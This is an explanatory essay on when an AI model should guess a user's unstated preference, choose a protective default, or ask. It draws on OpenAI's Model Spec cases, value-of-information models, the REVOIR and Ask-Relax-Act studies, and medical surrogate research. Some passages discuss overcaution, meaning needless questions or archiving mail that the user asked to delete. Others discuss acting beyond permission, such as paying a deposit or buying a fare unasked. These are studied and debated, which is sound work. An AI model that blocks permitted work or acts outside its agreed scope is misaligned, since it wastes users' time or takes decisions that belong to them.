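# When an AI assistant should presume a user's preference and when it should ask

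## Three ways to handle a preference the user has not stated

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that responds to requests in ordinary language with answers, text, code, or actions such as booking a table or deleting a file. People seldom tell it everything relevant to a request. Someone who types "book dinner for six on Friday" probably has preferences they haven't mentioned about the price, the distance, and whether there will be food for a vegetarian guest.

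An *underspecified request* is one that leaves out a preference on which the right response depends. Every request leaves something out, but most omissions are harmless and don't make the request underspecified. For example, the dinner request also doesn't specify which of two equally good tables the party should get, but either would do.

Users leave preferences unstated for several reasons. Some preferences seem too obvious to mention, and would be obvious to a friend or a long-serving secretary. Others would take longer to explain than the task is worth. Often the user does not know there is a choice to make, or has no preference until they see the options, so even a very careful request would leave the same gap. The assistant's limited context makes these gaps harder to fill. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model can rely only on what it observes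 in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output afterwards.

The assistant can *presume*, which means acting on a guess about what the user wants without asking. For example, it might book an Italian restaurant for half past seven because most groups of six would be happy with that. The drawback is that when a guess is wrong, someone has to notice the mistake and fix it, if it can still be fixed. A user may never notice a wrong guess if they get a decent answer to a slightly different question from the one they had in mind.

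A more cautious assistant looks for a *protective default*. A *default* is what happens if the person expresses no choice, and a protective one does little harm if the guess about the person is wrong. It can differ from the *majority default*, which matches what most people in that position would choose. For example, the most popular restaurant may require a nonrefundable deposit, so the protective default is a table that the user can cancel for free, even if fewer people would have picked it. Similarly, an assistant told to clear out old promotional emails can archive them instead of deleting them. The drawback is overcaution. If the user wanted to free up storage, the archived mail still takes up space, and the user has to come back and finish the job. It is also not always clear which action is the cautious one, since a delay in booking that is harmless on Monday may leave the party without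 a table by Thursday.

The assistant can also ask the user. Before doing the work, it can ask a *clarifying question* about what the user wants ("Does anyone have dietary restrictions?"). Or it can make an *approval request*, which is a request for a yes or no to a specific action it proposes ("Shall I pay the $60 deposit?"). Both take the user's time and attention and cause delay, which can be long if the user has walked away from the screen. The user may not know the answer, and people who see many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them.

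A *stated assumption* combines presuming and asking. The assistant acts on a guess and tells the user what it guessed, which spares the user a question but still lets them correct the guess. This only works if the user reads the statement and corrects it before any harm is done. For example, "I assumed you meant your wife" is little help after the message has gone to someone else.

### The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

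AI developers have started to write down how their assistants should choose among these approaches. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, and that there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI has revised its document, the Model Spec, repeatedly since 2024. The rule and cases that follow come from the version of 27 October 2025.

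In that version, OpenAI (2025) assumes that the assistant rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values or context. It tells the assistant to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". Before doing so, the assistant should look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. It should then normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt. Where it can, it should ask its question and begin preliminary work at the same time. OpenAI suggests replacing trivial questions with stated assumptions. Its examples of high-stakes cases are a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex.

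If an action is logically necessary to fulfil the request, the assistant should tell the user what it will do but need not wait for approval. For example, a user who asks it to book a flight should not have to approve each field of the booking form. If an action goes beyond what the request clearly implies, the assistant should get confirmation first.

OpenAI gives no formula for weighing a guess against a question. It says that a mistake can waste tokens and time or do other damage, and that asking takes the user's time and delays the result. It is vaguer about how likely the guess is to be right, which it covers only with words like "uncertainty" and "ambiguous". Any calculation needs that probability, and OpenAI's own cases are hard to explain without it.

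OpenAI also gives this rule its lowest level of authority, "guideline", which means that context alone can override it. For example, a user who has answered the last three questions with "just pick one" has in effect changed the rule for the rest of the conversation.

When the assistant guesses a preference, OpenAI tells it to presume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid unnecessary questions. This guidance appears in a separate section on assuming good intentions. The section has the highest rank, "root", so neither developers nor users can switch it off, but any explicit or implied instruction overrides the presumption itself. OpenAI also tells the assistant to presume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and human flourishing.

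"Average" and "reasonable" are different standards. The average preference is what most people want, so an assistant that followed it would apply majority defaults. The reasonable preference depends partly on a judgement about what people ought to want, or at least about what nobody could fairly complain of. The two standards agree for most small gaps in a request. The average depends on which people are counted, so a guess that suits the typical American user may suit few users in Osaka. Where people divide evenly, there is no average preference.

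OpenAI has changed the heading of its Model Spec rule on clarifying questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the original 2024 wording as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz covered in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the heading put stating assumptions before asking, and by October 2025 it began with considering uncertainty. Headings are weak evidence of how models behave, but these suggest that OpenAI came to see asking as one option among several.

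### Four cases

OpenAI illustrates the rule with short exchanges, marking some responses as compliant and others as violations.

In one OpenAI example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Opening with the question "New York or Minnesota?" is a violation. OpenAI labels this a case for guessing and stating the assumption. It gives no reasons, but they are easy to supply. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and has the better-known universities, so the guess is probably right. If it is wrong, the user spends a few seconds typing a correction. Asking first would take about as much time from every user, including those who meant New York.

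A user who asks who is on the Giants' roster could mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants of Japanese baseball. OpenAI accepts a clarifying question here, and its label for the case also allows a comprehensive answer. Giving only the San Francisco roster is a violation. But if the assistant remembers from earlier conversations that the user is a San Francisco fan, it can give that roster without asking.

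The stakes in the two cases are about equal, since a wrong roster is as easy to replace as a wrong list of colleges. The difference must be mostly in how likely a guess is to be right. One Rochester is a much better guess than the other, but no team called the Giants is a much better guess than the rest unless the assistant has something in memory that points to one. But an assistant could still treat the Giants like Rochester, giving the San Francisco roster and adding "tell me if you meant the football team", and it is not obvious that users would prefer a question.

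In the third case, a user asks for help with a Valentine's Day card to their husband. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether there are memories or qualities the user would like to mention. It marks as a violation a finished card of stock phrases with a placeholder for the husband's name, and comments that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation". The assistant should ask even though a bad card is easy to redo, because the missing information is most of what makes the card worth sending, and it is private, so knowing what the average person would write does not help much.

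This verdict conflicts slightly with OpenAI's general advice to attempt the task and ask at the same time. A short draft with the same two questions would satisfy both, and some users find it easier to react to a draft than to describe one in advance.

In the fourth case, a developer building software on OpenAI's models sends a short Python function that reads a configuration file and asks for a JavaScript translation, with instructions to output only valid code. OpenAI marks the reply "What runtime environment will the code be executed in?" as a violation. The question is still sensible, because JavaScript can run inside or outside a web browser and the two settings handle files differently. The compliant response is a translation for Node.js, a common way of running JavaScript outside the browser, with that choice noted in a comment on the first line.

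When developers use a model in this way, another program often processes the response and needs it in a precise format, and the assistant cannot tell whether anyone is there to read it. A question in place of code would break the program, and there might be nobody to answer it. The comment states the assumption without affecting how the code runs, and a person can find it later.

The assistant can sometimes word its response to fit every possibility, so it needs neither to guess nor to ask. When a user asks what to ask a nurse before a procedure, OpenAI wants the assistant to write "your nurse" and not "her". This is the best approach when it has no drawbacks, but it does not help with a restaurant booking, which has to be at one restaurant.

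### A statement of intent from one developer

This is OpenAI's account of how its models should behave. Other developers may make different choices, and OpenAI's own models may not always follow the Spec. OpenAI describes it as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead, and says that training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. The cases are therefore good evidence of what one large developer thinks a sensible assistant would do, but not that its judgement is correct or that users are better off when assistants follow it.

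OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, and a larger reorganization followed on 29 October 2026. The new text repeats the warning that production models do not yet fully reflect it, according to the German news site KIberblick (*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has added a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, which is the issue in the Giants case (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). If that is right, the model should still cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification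 or offer safer alternatives as needed.

The new version limits presumption more clearly. The model can use a guess about an unstated preference to fill a gap in a request, but not to overrule the request. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it may not treat its prediction that the user will have second thoughts as a decision the user has already made.

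### Why compare with medicine

Medicine is a useful comparison because there, too, one party acts and another lives with the result. Patients, like users, also differ in what they value. One man with early prostate cancer will accept a risk of incontinence for a better chance of removing the tumour, while another with the same scan will not. A decision is called *preference-sensitive* when it has several reasonable options and the best one depends on the person's values. Doctors must also sometimes presume, sometimes take the cautious course and sometimes ask. Courts have ruled on when each is acceptable, and researchers have measured some of the effects. OpenAI borrows a term from medicine when it says that an assistant seeking approval for a sensitive or irreversible action should make clear what information it will send and to whom, so that the user can give "informed consent".

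The comparison is limited mainly because most of what assistants do is easy to redo. A user who dislikes the card can get another in seconds, but nobody can reverse the removal of a prostate. Rules developed for surgery therefore tend to require more questions than are needed for a task like listing colleges. They fit much better for payments, sent messages and deleted files, which make up a small share of requests to assistants but many of the mistakes that users cannot easily undo.

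## Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a wrong guess

Four numbers are enough to turn OpenAI's advice on guessing and asking into a definite rule. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant guesses the user's preference correctly, and *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess. Let *c* be the loss from asking a question, including the user's time, the interruption and any delay. Let *s* be the loss from taking the protective option, which is mostly the trouble of finishing a job the assistant left half done. The three losses must be in the same unit, which for everyday tasks can be minutes of the user's time.

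If an assistant's guess is right with probability *p*, and only a wrong guess causes a loss, *L*, then acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking has a loss of *c*, provided that the answer settles the matter, and the protective option has a loss of *s*. The assistant should choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

If there is no protective option, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. For example, if a wrong answer wastes ten seconds of the user's time and a question takes four, the assistant should guess when it is more than 60% sure. OpenAI's verdicts on Rochester and the Giants fit this rule. If 80% of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, guessing wastes two seconds on average, so the assistant should guess. If only 40% of people who ask about the Giants mean the San Francisco team, guessing wastes six seconds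 on average, so it should ask.

### The email clean-up

In another of OpenAI's cases, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out that both actions could be hard to undo. It should offer to show the user a list before unsubscribing, suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them, and ask if that sounds good. OpenAI considers it a violation to start deleting right away.

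The user has clearly asked for deletion, but it is uncertain which messages they would be happy to lose. A promotional email might contain a voucher or a booking code. Let *p* = 0.9 be the probability that the user will miss none of the deleted messages. Even if each of a hundred messages has only a one in a thousand chance of mattering, the chance that none of them matters is about 90%. Suppose that replacing a lost message takes an hour, asking a question takes a minute, and archiving takes up half a minute of the user's time later on. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

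| Situation | Delete | Archive | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is permanent | 6 min | 0.5 min | 1 min | Archive |
| User can restore deleted mail in 2 minutes | 0.2 min | 0.5 min | 1 min | Delete |
| Deletion is permanent and the mailbox is full, so archiving costs 5 minutes | 6 min | 5 min | 1 min | Ask |

The assistant is equally sure of its guess in all three rows. The best option depends on how the email system works, which the assistant can look up without asking the user.

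A rough estimate of *p*, the probability that the user wants deletion, is enough. When deletion is permanent, it beats archiving only if *p* is above about 99.2%, so the choice is the same whether *p* is 85% or 95%. It matters much more whether a mistake wastes two minutes or sixty.

Asking is less attractive when answers are unreliable. Users misread questions, answer in a hurry, or don't remember what is in their mailbox. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant does the right thing after hearing the answer. The expected loss from asking is then *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and asking beats guessing only if (*q* − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. With a full mailbox and *q* = 0.97, the expected loss is 2.8 minutes, and asking is still the best option. With *q* = 0.93, it is 5.2 minutes, and archiving is slightly better. If the user's answers are no more accurate than the assistant's guesses, there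 is no point in asking.

Stating an assumption helps by lowering *L*. Suppose the assistant deletes the mail and tells the user, and the mail system keeps deleted messages for a day. If 80% of users read the note in time and fix any mistake in two minutes, while the rest lose an hour, the average loss from a mistake falls from 60 minutes to 13.6. The expected loss from deleting then falls from 6 minutes to about 1.4, which is close to the cost of a question but still higher than the expected loss from archiving.

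### From Howard to assistance games

The idea behind this rule appears in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where the decision theorist Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid before submitting its own. His answer was the difference between the company's expected profit if it can learn that number before choosing its bid and its expected profit if it must bid without knowing. If the company would make the same bid whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing to it.

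This difference is the *value of information*. A reliable answer from the mailbox's owner would spare the assistant the whole cost of its best alternative to asking, so the answer is worth (1 − *p*)*L* or *s*, whichever is smaller. When deletion is permanent, the assistant could archive the mail instead, so the answer is worth only half a minute, which is less than the minute it takes to ask. When the mailbox is full, the answer is worth five minutes. The three-way rule therefore amounts to asking when the answer is worth more than the cost of the question.

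In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers help without being asked. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program that could open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user would want this, and then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

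Horvitz gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, depending on what the system did and whether the user wanted the service. Let *B* be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the service, and *H* how much worse it is when they don't. Acting beats doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the service is above *H*/(*B* + *H*). Adding the option of asking usually produces two thresholds. For example, suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, doing nothing scores 0.3 and 0.9, and asking scores 0.9 and 0.7. The system should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 87.5%, and act above that. If questions are annoying enough, the middle range disappears and the system should never ask.

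The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before it acts. Someone in a rush loses more when help doesn't come, so the system can act when it is less sure. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain, because this saves the user from undoing things. He studied how long users read a message before they wanted the calendar, but did not report testing whether the thresholds left users better off.

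LookOut had to judge whether the user had one particular goal, but most requests to a modern assistant could mean many things, and the conversation can last several turns. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a more general model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a payoff that depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start. The assistant therefore has a reason to learn from what the person says and does. Asking a question is one of its possible moves, and a good one if the answer is likely to raise the shared payoff by more than asking lowers it.

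### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts assistance games to conversations with language models. In this version, the payoff is how well the final result fits what the user intended, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong responses. Finding the best policy would require planning over every way the conversation could go, which is not feasible, so the paper's method, REVOIR, plans one step ahead.

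One example question, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", is ambiguous because the film has several versions with different actors. In the question-answering tests, REVOIR first has a language model list five things the user might mean. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are its estimate of how likely each meaning is, and it recalculates them after each message.

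REVOIR then generates five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the answer the user would give under each intent, updates its belief based on that answer, and writes the response it would then give. A language model scores how well the response fits the possible intents. The value of asking is the average score minus the cost of the question and the answer.

REVOIR calculates the value of acting by generating the response it would give now and averaging that response's scores in the same way. If the user can correct the response, REVOIR adds the expected gain from a second attempt, minus the burden on the user of writing the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

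Letting the user correct a wrong answer can make it better to answer than to ask. Suppose REVOIR gives a weight of 0.7 to the 1947 film, in which Edmund Gwenn played the part. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each message the user has to write subtracts 0.05. If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, the expected score is 0.7 for answering "Edmund Gwenn" and 0.95 for asking, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct the answer, the expected score for answering at once rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985, so REVOIR answers. Answering now scores higher because only the 30% of users who meant another version have to write a correction, while every user would have to reply to a question.

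This calculation assumes that the user recognizes a wrong answer. In the experiments, the simulated user checked the answer against the intended version. A real person who had just watched the 1994 remake might accept "Edmund Gwenn" and never find out it was wrong.

### Why less uncertainty is not always better

Many earlier methods choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, and keep asking until the assistant is confident enough. They usually measure this reduction by *expected information gain*, the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is one bit when two possibilities are equally likely, and zero when the assistant is certain.

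Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty can favour the wrong one. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the user reads email mostly on a phone or on a laptop. Asking would remove a full bit of uncertainty, but the answer is worth nothing because it would not change which messages the assistant deletes. If the assistant is 95% sure that none of the messages contains a voucher the user still needs, asking about vouchers would remove only about 0.29 bits. But if losing a voucher is as bad as losing an hour, and the assistant would otherwise delete everything, the answer is worth three minutes on average.

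Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their measure reduces to information gain when costs are left out and the payoff is the assistant's confidence in the user's true intent rather than the quality of the result. They also restate Howard's result that, before costs, reliable information cannot make a good decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always take the action it would have taken anyway. The information helps only if at least one possible answer would change that action.

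To test the difference, the researchers compared REVOIR with REIGN, a version that seeks information gain instead of better answers. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the highest limits on message length, REIGN asked about nine questions per conversation and REVOIR fewer than six. REVOIR's answers scored slightly higher, at 0.553 out of 1 against 0.536.

### Results with simulated users

These scores come from CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to play a user with a particular meaning in mind and to grade the final answers. Besides REIGN, they compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides for itself whether to ask.

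With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, REVOIR gave more correct answers than ReAct. REIGN and a method that asked until it reached a set level of confidence came close to REVOIR when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR's advantage over ReAct was much smaller with Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions per conversation, while REVOIR scored 0.540 with 3.1. Answering without any questions scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619. REVOIR also used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct because it simulates many answers. The extra computation may be worthwhile if computing is cheap and the user's time is valuable.

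REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it. With the same small model and the most generous limits, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, so users stepped in less often overall. With the tightest limits, it asked about half as many questions, but the total including corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN hardly changed how much it asked.

These tests penalized a message only when it exceeded a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, so REVOIR treated most short questions as having no penalty. This is a poor model of *c* for someone who is busy with something else, since even a five-word question interrupts them. A fixed penalty for each question would probably make REVOIR ask less.

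The second test, ADAPT, involves cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as making an omelet for a user who has not mentioned that they want non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. Patel and colleagues, who created ADAPT, had trained a model to ask clarifying questions. That model satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

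REVOIR with examples scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, it matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions. So the examples seem to account for much of its lead in satisfying preferences, but the reduction in questions does not depend on them.

Giving a model more time to reason did not make it better at deciding when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini running ReAct, it asked very few questions at any setting above "low", and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. This finding is about ordinary ReAct agents, not REVOIR.

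The main weakness of these results is that language models played the users. Nine people checked some of the conversations, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated ones, because they are less fussy or miss mistakes.

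The researchers also made the simulated user inattentive, with 20% of its replies saying something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for this, but still gave the most correct answers when it could not be corrected. ReAct got worse as dismissive replies became more common.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that ask questions. Its direct answers tended to cover several meanings at once. For example, it answered the question about Santa with a list of four versions and their actors. The scores were higher partly because the grading did not penalize long answers, but a short list may well be better than a question when it covers everything the user could have meant.

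### When one action suits every possibility

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a strict rule that needs no probabilities. The assistant considers every preference consistent with what the user has said and works out which actions would be acceptable under each. If some action is acceptable under all of them, the assistant should take it. If each preference could be satisfied but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If nothing satisfies the user's fixed requirements, it should propose the least disruptive permitted change to them, called a repair.

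For example, suppose a group choosing an apartment hasn't said whether it prefers a balcony or a second bathroom. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant doesn't need to ask. If the best apartment depends on the group's preference, the assistant should ask. If no apartment is within both the budget and the maximum commute, knowing the preference won't help, so the assistant should propose a higher budget or a longer commute instead.

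The three-way cost rule leaves out repair, which assistants need. Asking about preferences wastes time when no answer could make the task possible.

In other respects the cost rule is better. Li and colleagues' rule makes the assistant ask whenever no action suits every possibility, even if one possibility is very unlikely and a mistake would be trivial. The assistant would have to ask which of two equally convenient meeting times the user prefers, even if it were 99% sure and could move the meeting in seconds. Li and colleagues' rule works best for tasks where the possibilities are few and well defined, or where a mistake would be very serious.

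Li and colleagues tested models on choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people to each other. They built the 4,320 tasks in pairs that shared the same kind of gap or constraint, but the right response was to act in one task and to ask or propose a repair in the other. A program computed the right decisions, so the results do not depend on another model's judgement.

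GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.6% of pairs. It failed on about 14% of the tasks where it should have acted and less than 1% of those where it should have asked or proposed a repair. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on about 22% and 4% of these tasks, respectively. Both models mostly went wrong by intervening when they already had enough information.

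This looks like the opposite of the ReAct result, where models asked too little, but the tasks differ. A question about an old film always has some plausible answer, and a model can give it without considering whether to ask. The tasks in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* offer asking as an explicit option, and finding an action that suits every possibility can take a lot of calculation. A model that fails to find one may ask as if none existed.

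The effect of the instructions fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues spelled out what a response had to contain, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a subset of the tasks rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. When they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, accuracy rose to 97.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. Once the format was clear, reminding the model that it could intervene made little further difference. So having an assistant work out what it would do under each answer may help more than telling it to ask more or less often.

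Many responses also failed a stricter check of their content, but much of this was due to unclear instructions. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose repair in all 720 tasks that needed it, but all of those responses failed the check because they left a required field empty. With clearer instructions, the share of its responses that were fully correct rose from 51% to 94%.

### Does permission matter when the guess is right?

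Under the cost rule, the only reason not to presume is that the guess may be wrong. As *p* approaches 1, the cost of presuming falls toward zero and the assistant never asks. Many people would object that some decisions belong to the user even if the assistant knows what the user would choose. A surgeon who extends an operation on an unconscious patient may be right that the patient would have agreed, but the patient can still complain that nobody asked. Someone whose assistant pays a $60 deposit without permission might have the same complaint, even if they would have paid it themselves.

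A defender of the rule can reply that acting without permission is another cost, *k*. It applies whether or not the guess is right, so the expected cost of presuming is *k* + (1 − *p*)*L*. If *k* is greater than *c*, the cost of asking, the assistant should ask even when it is certain of the user's preference.

This helps to explain OpenAI's verdict on the email clean-up. With the original numbers, the assistant should archive the mail without asking. But the user asked for deletion and has not agreed to archiving. If going against the instruction without permission adds a penalty equivalent to one minute, the total penalty for archiving is 1.5 minutes, and asking has the lowest penalty of the options.

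One problem with the reply is that nobody knows how large *k* is. Users could set it, as they could set the utilities in LookOut, but few could say how many minutes their permission is worth.

The other is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite cost. Suppose a cheap fare expires while the user is asleep, and waiting for an answer could cost them $200. Unless *k* is larger than that, a confident assistant should buy the ticket. Some users would be delighted, but those who think spending the money is their decision will say the size of the saving is irrelevant. Making *k* infinite would rule out the purchase, but doing so for every unstated preference would force the assistant to ask about every detail of every task.

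OpenAI limits where the assistant may choose between asking and guessing. The user and the assistant first agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the tasks the assistant may take on, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through a saved travel account. The assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour deadline, states its assumption that the user prefers nonstop flights, and asks for approval once before making the bookings. It may not go outside the scope without new approval, even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. Unlike the advice on clarifying questions, this rule has the highest level of authority.

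How wide the scope should be still depends on the downsides of asking and of guessing wrong. OpenAI wants it narrow enough to avoid surprises, but not so narrow that users have to approve trivial actions and start approving everything out of habit.

There is a good case for a fixed limit even if only outcomes matter. The assistant estimates *p* and *L*, so if it is overconfident, it will follow the rule and go ahead when it should have asked. A spending limit of $4,000 still works when those estimates are wrong. The assistant can therefore use the rule to fill gaps in what the user has asked for, but the rule is a poor justification for doing something the user has not agreed to.

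## How accurately another person's preferences can be predicted

The choice between guessing and asking depends on *p*, the probability that a guess about someone's preference is right. Some of the best measurements of *p* come from medicine, because relatives often have to guess what an unconscious or confused patient would want. A *surrogate*, usually a close relative or someone the patient chose in advance, decides for a patient who cannot, and is normally supposed to make the decision the patient would have made.

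### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates with hypothetical cases, because a patient in a coma can't confirm whether a surrogate's guess is right. They ask people who can still make their own decisions what treatment they would want in a certain situation, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one case, people imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. They then say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

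*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 151 cases and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. An assistant that guessed this well would be wrong about a third of the time, so it should ask whenever a question would burden the user less than about a third as much as a wrong guess.

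Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about dementia and similar conditions, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. Talking seemed to help in two small studies it includes. In one, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. But ordinary family conversations may mostly make surrogates more confident. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research found that surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care were less likely to say they didn't know what the patient wanted, but not clearly more likely to be right.

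The percentage of correct guesses can also be misleading when most people want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five patients who did not want the drug had a surrogate who predicted this.

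A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa was 0.18 for the tPA question and lower for the other three questions in the study, falling to −0.02 for a question about joining an experimental trial.

In the stroke study, surrogates who guessed wrong about less routine options more often predicted refusal. Seventeen wrongly predicted that the patient would refuse a procedure to remove the clot, and nine wrongly predicted acceptance. For joining a conventional clinical trial, the numbers were 34 and 18. This pattern may not hold for other decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates' errors partly reflect their own attitudes to risk, even when they try to follow their partner's wishes.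 If so, the direction of the error depends on the surrogate as well as the treatment.

### What doctors believe about their patients

Doctors know more than relatives about the treatment but usually less about the patient. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue in *Patients' Preferences Matter* that doctors often misjudge what patients want. In their most striking example, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but 59% did.

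These percentages come from very small samples. Mulley and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Clara Lee and others. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), apparently an earlier report of the same survey, reports answers about surgery from 15 patients and 14 providers. If those are the right samples, 7% is one woman and 71% is ten providers. The chemotherapy figures also fit, since 59% is ten of 17 patients and 96% is 26 of 27 providers. Respondents picked the three items that mattered most, so "a top priority" probably means one of those three. *Measuring decision quality: psychometric evaluation of a new instrument for breast cancer chemotherapy* describes the chemotherapy groups as convenience samples and the providers as multidisciplinary, so the providers were probably not all doctors.

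The gap over breast surgery is still too large to be explained by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is almost zero to 32% among patients (one of 15, or 7%) and 42% to 92% among providers (ten of 14). But the patients were survivors looking back on their decision, and some may have come to care less about a breast they had lost, so the 7% is weak evidence of what a newly diagnosed woman wants.

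*Measuring decision quality: psychometric evaluation of a new instrument for breast cancer surgery* reports a larger survey of 440 patients, 89% of whom had received surgery that matched their goals. This result is more reassuring, although these patients also stated their goals after surgery. Doctors can misjudge a patient's priorities and still recommend the treatment the patient would have chosen.

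Mulley and colleagues are more convincing when they explain why such mistakes persist. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who has a breast removed for cancer on her surgeon's advice. She later learns that a friend who also had breast cancer took hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan regrets the operation but doesn't complain, so her surgeon never finds out, whereas a surgeon who removed a healthy breast because of a laboratory mix-up would face an inquiry.

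Their remedy is for the doctor to form a provisional view from data on what similar patients have wanted, then test it in conversation with the patient. They warn doctors never to assume that a patient is average. Unfortunately, they cite the 7% figure as an example of useful data.

### Predicting from other people's answers

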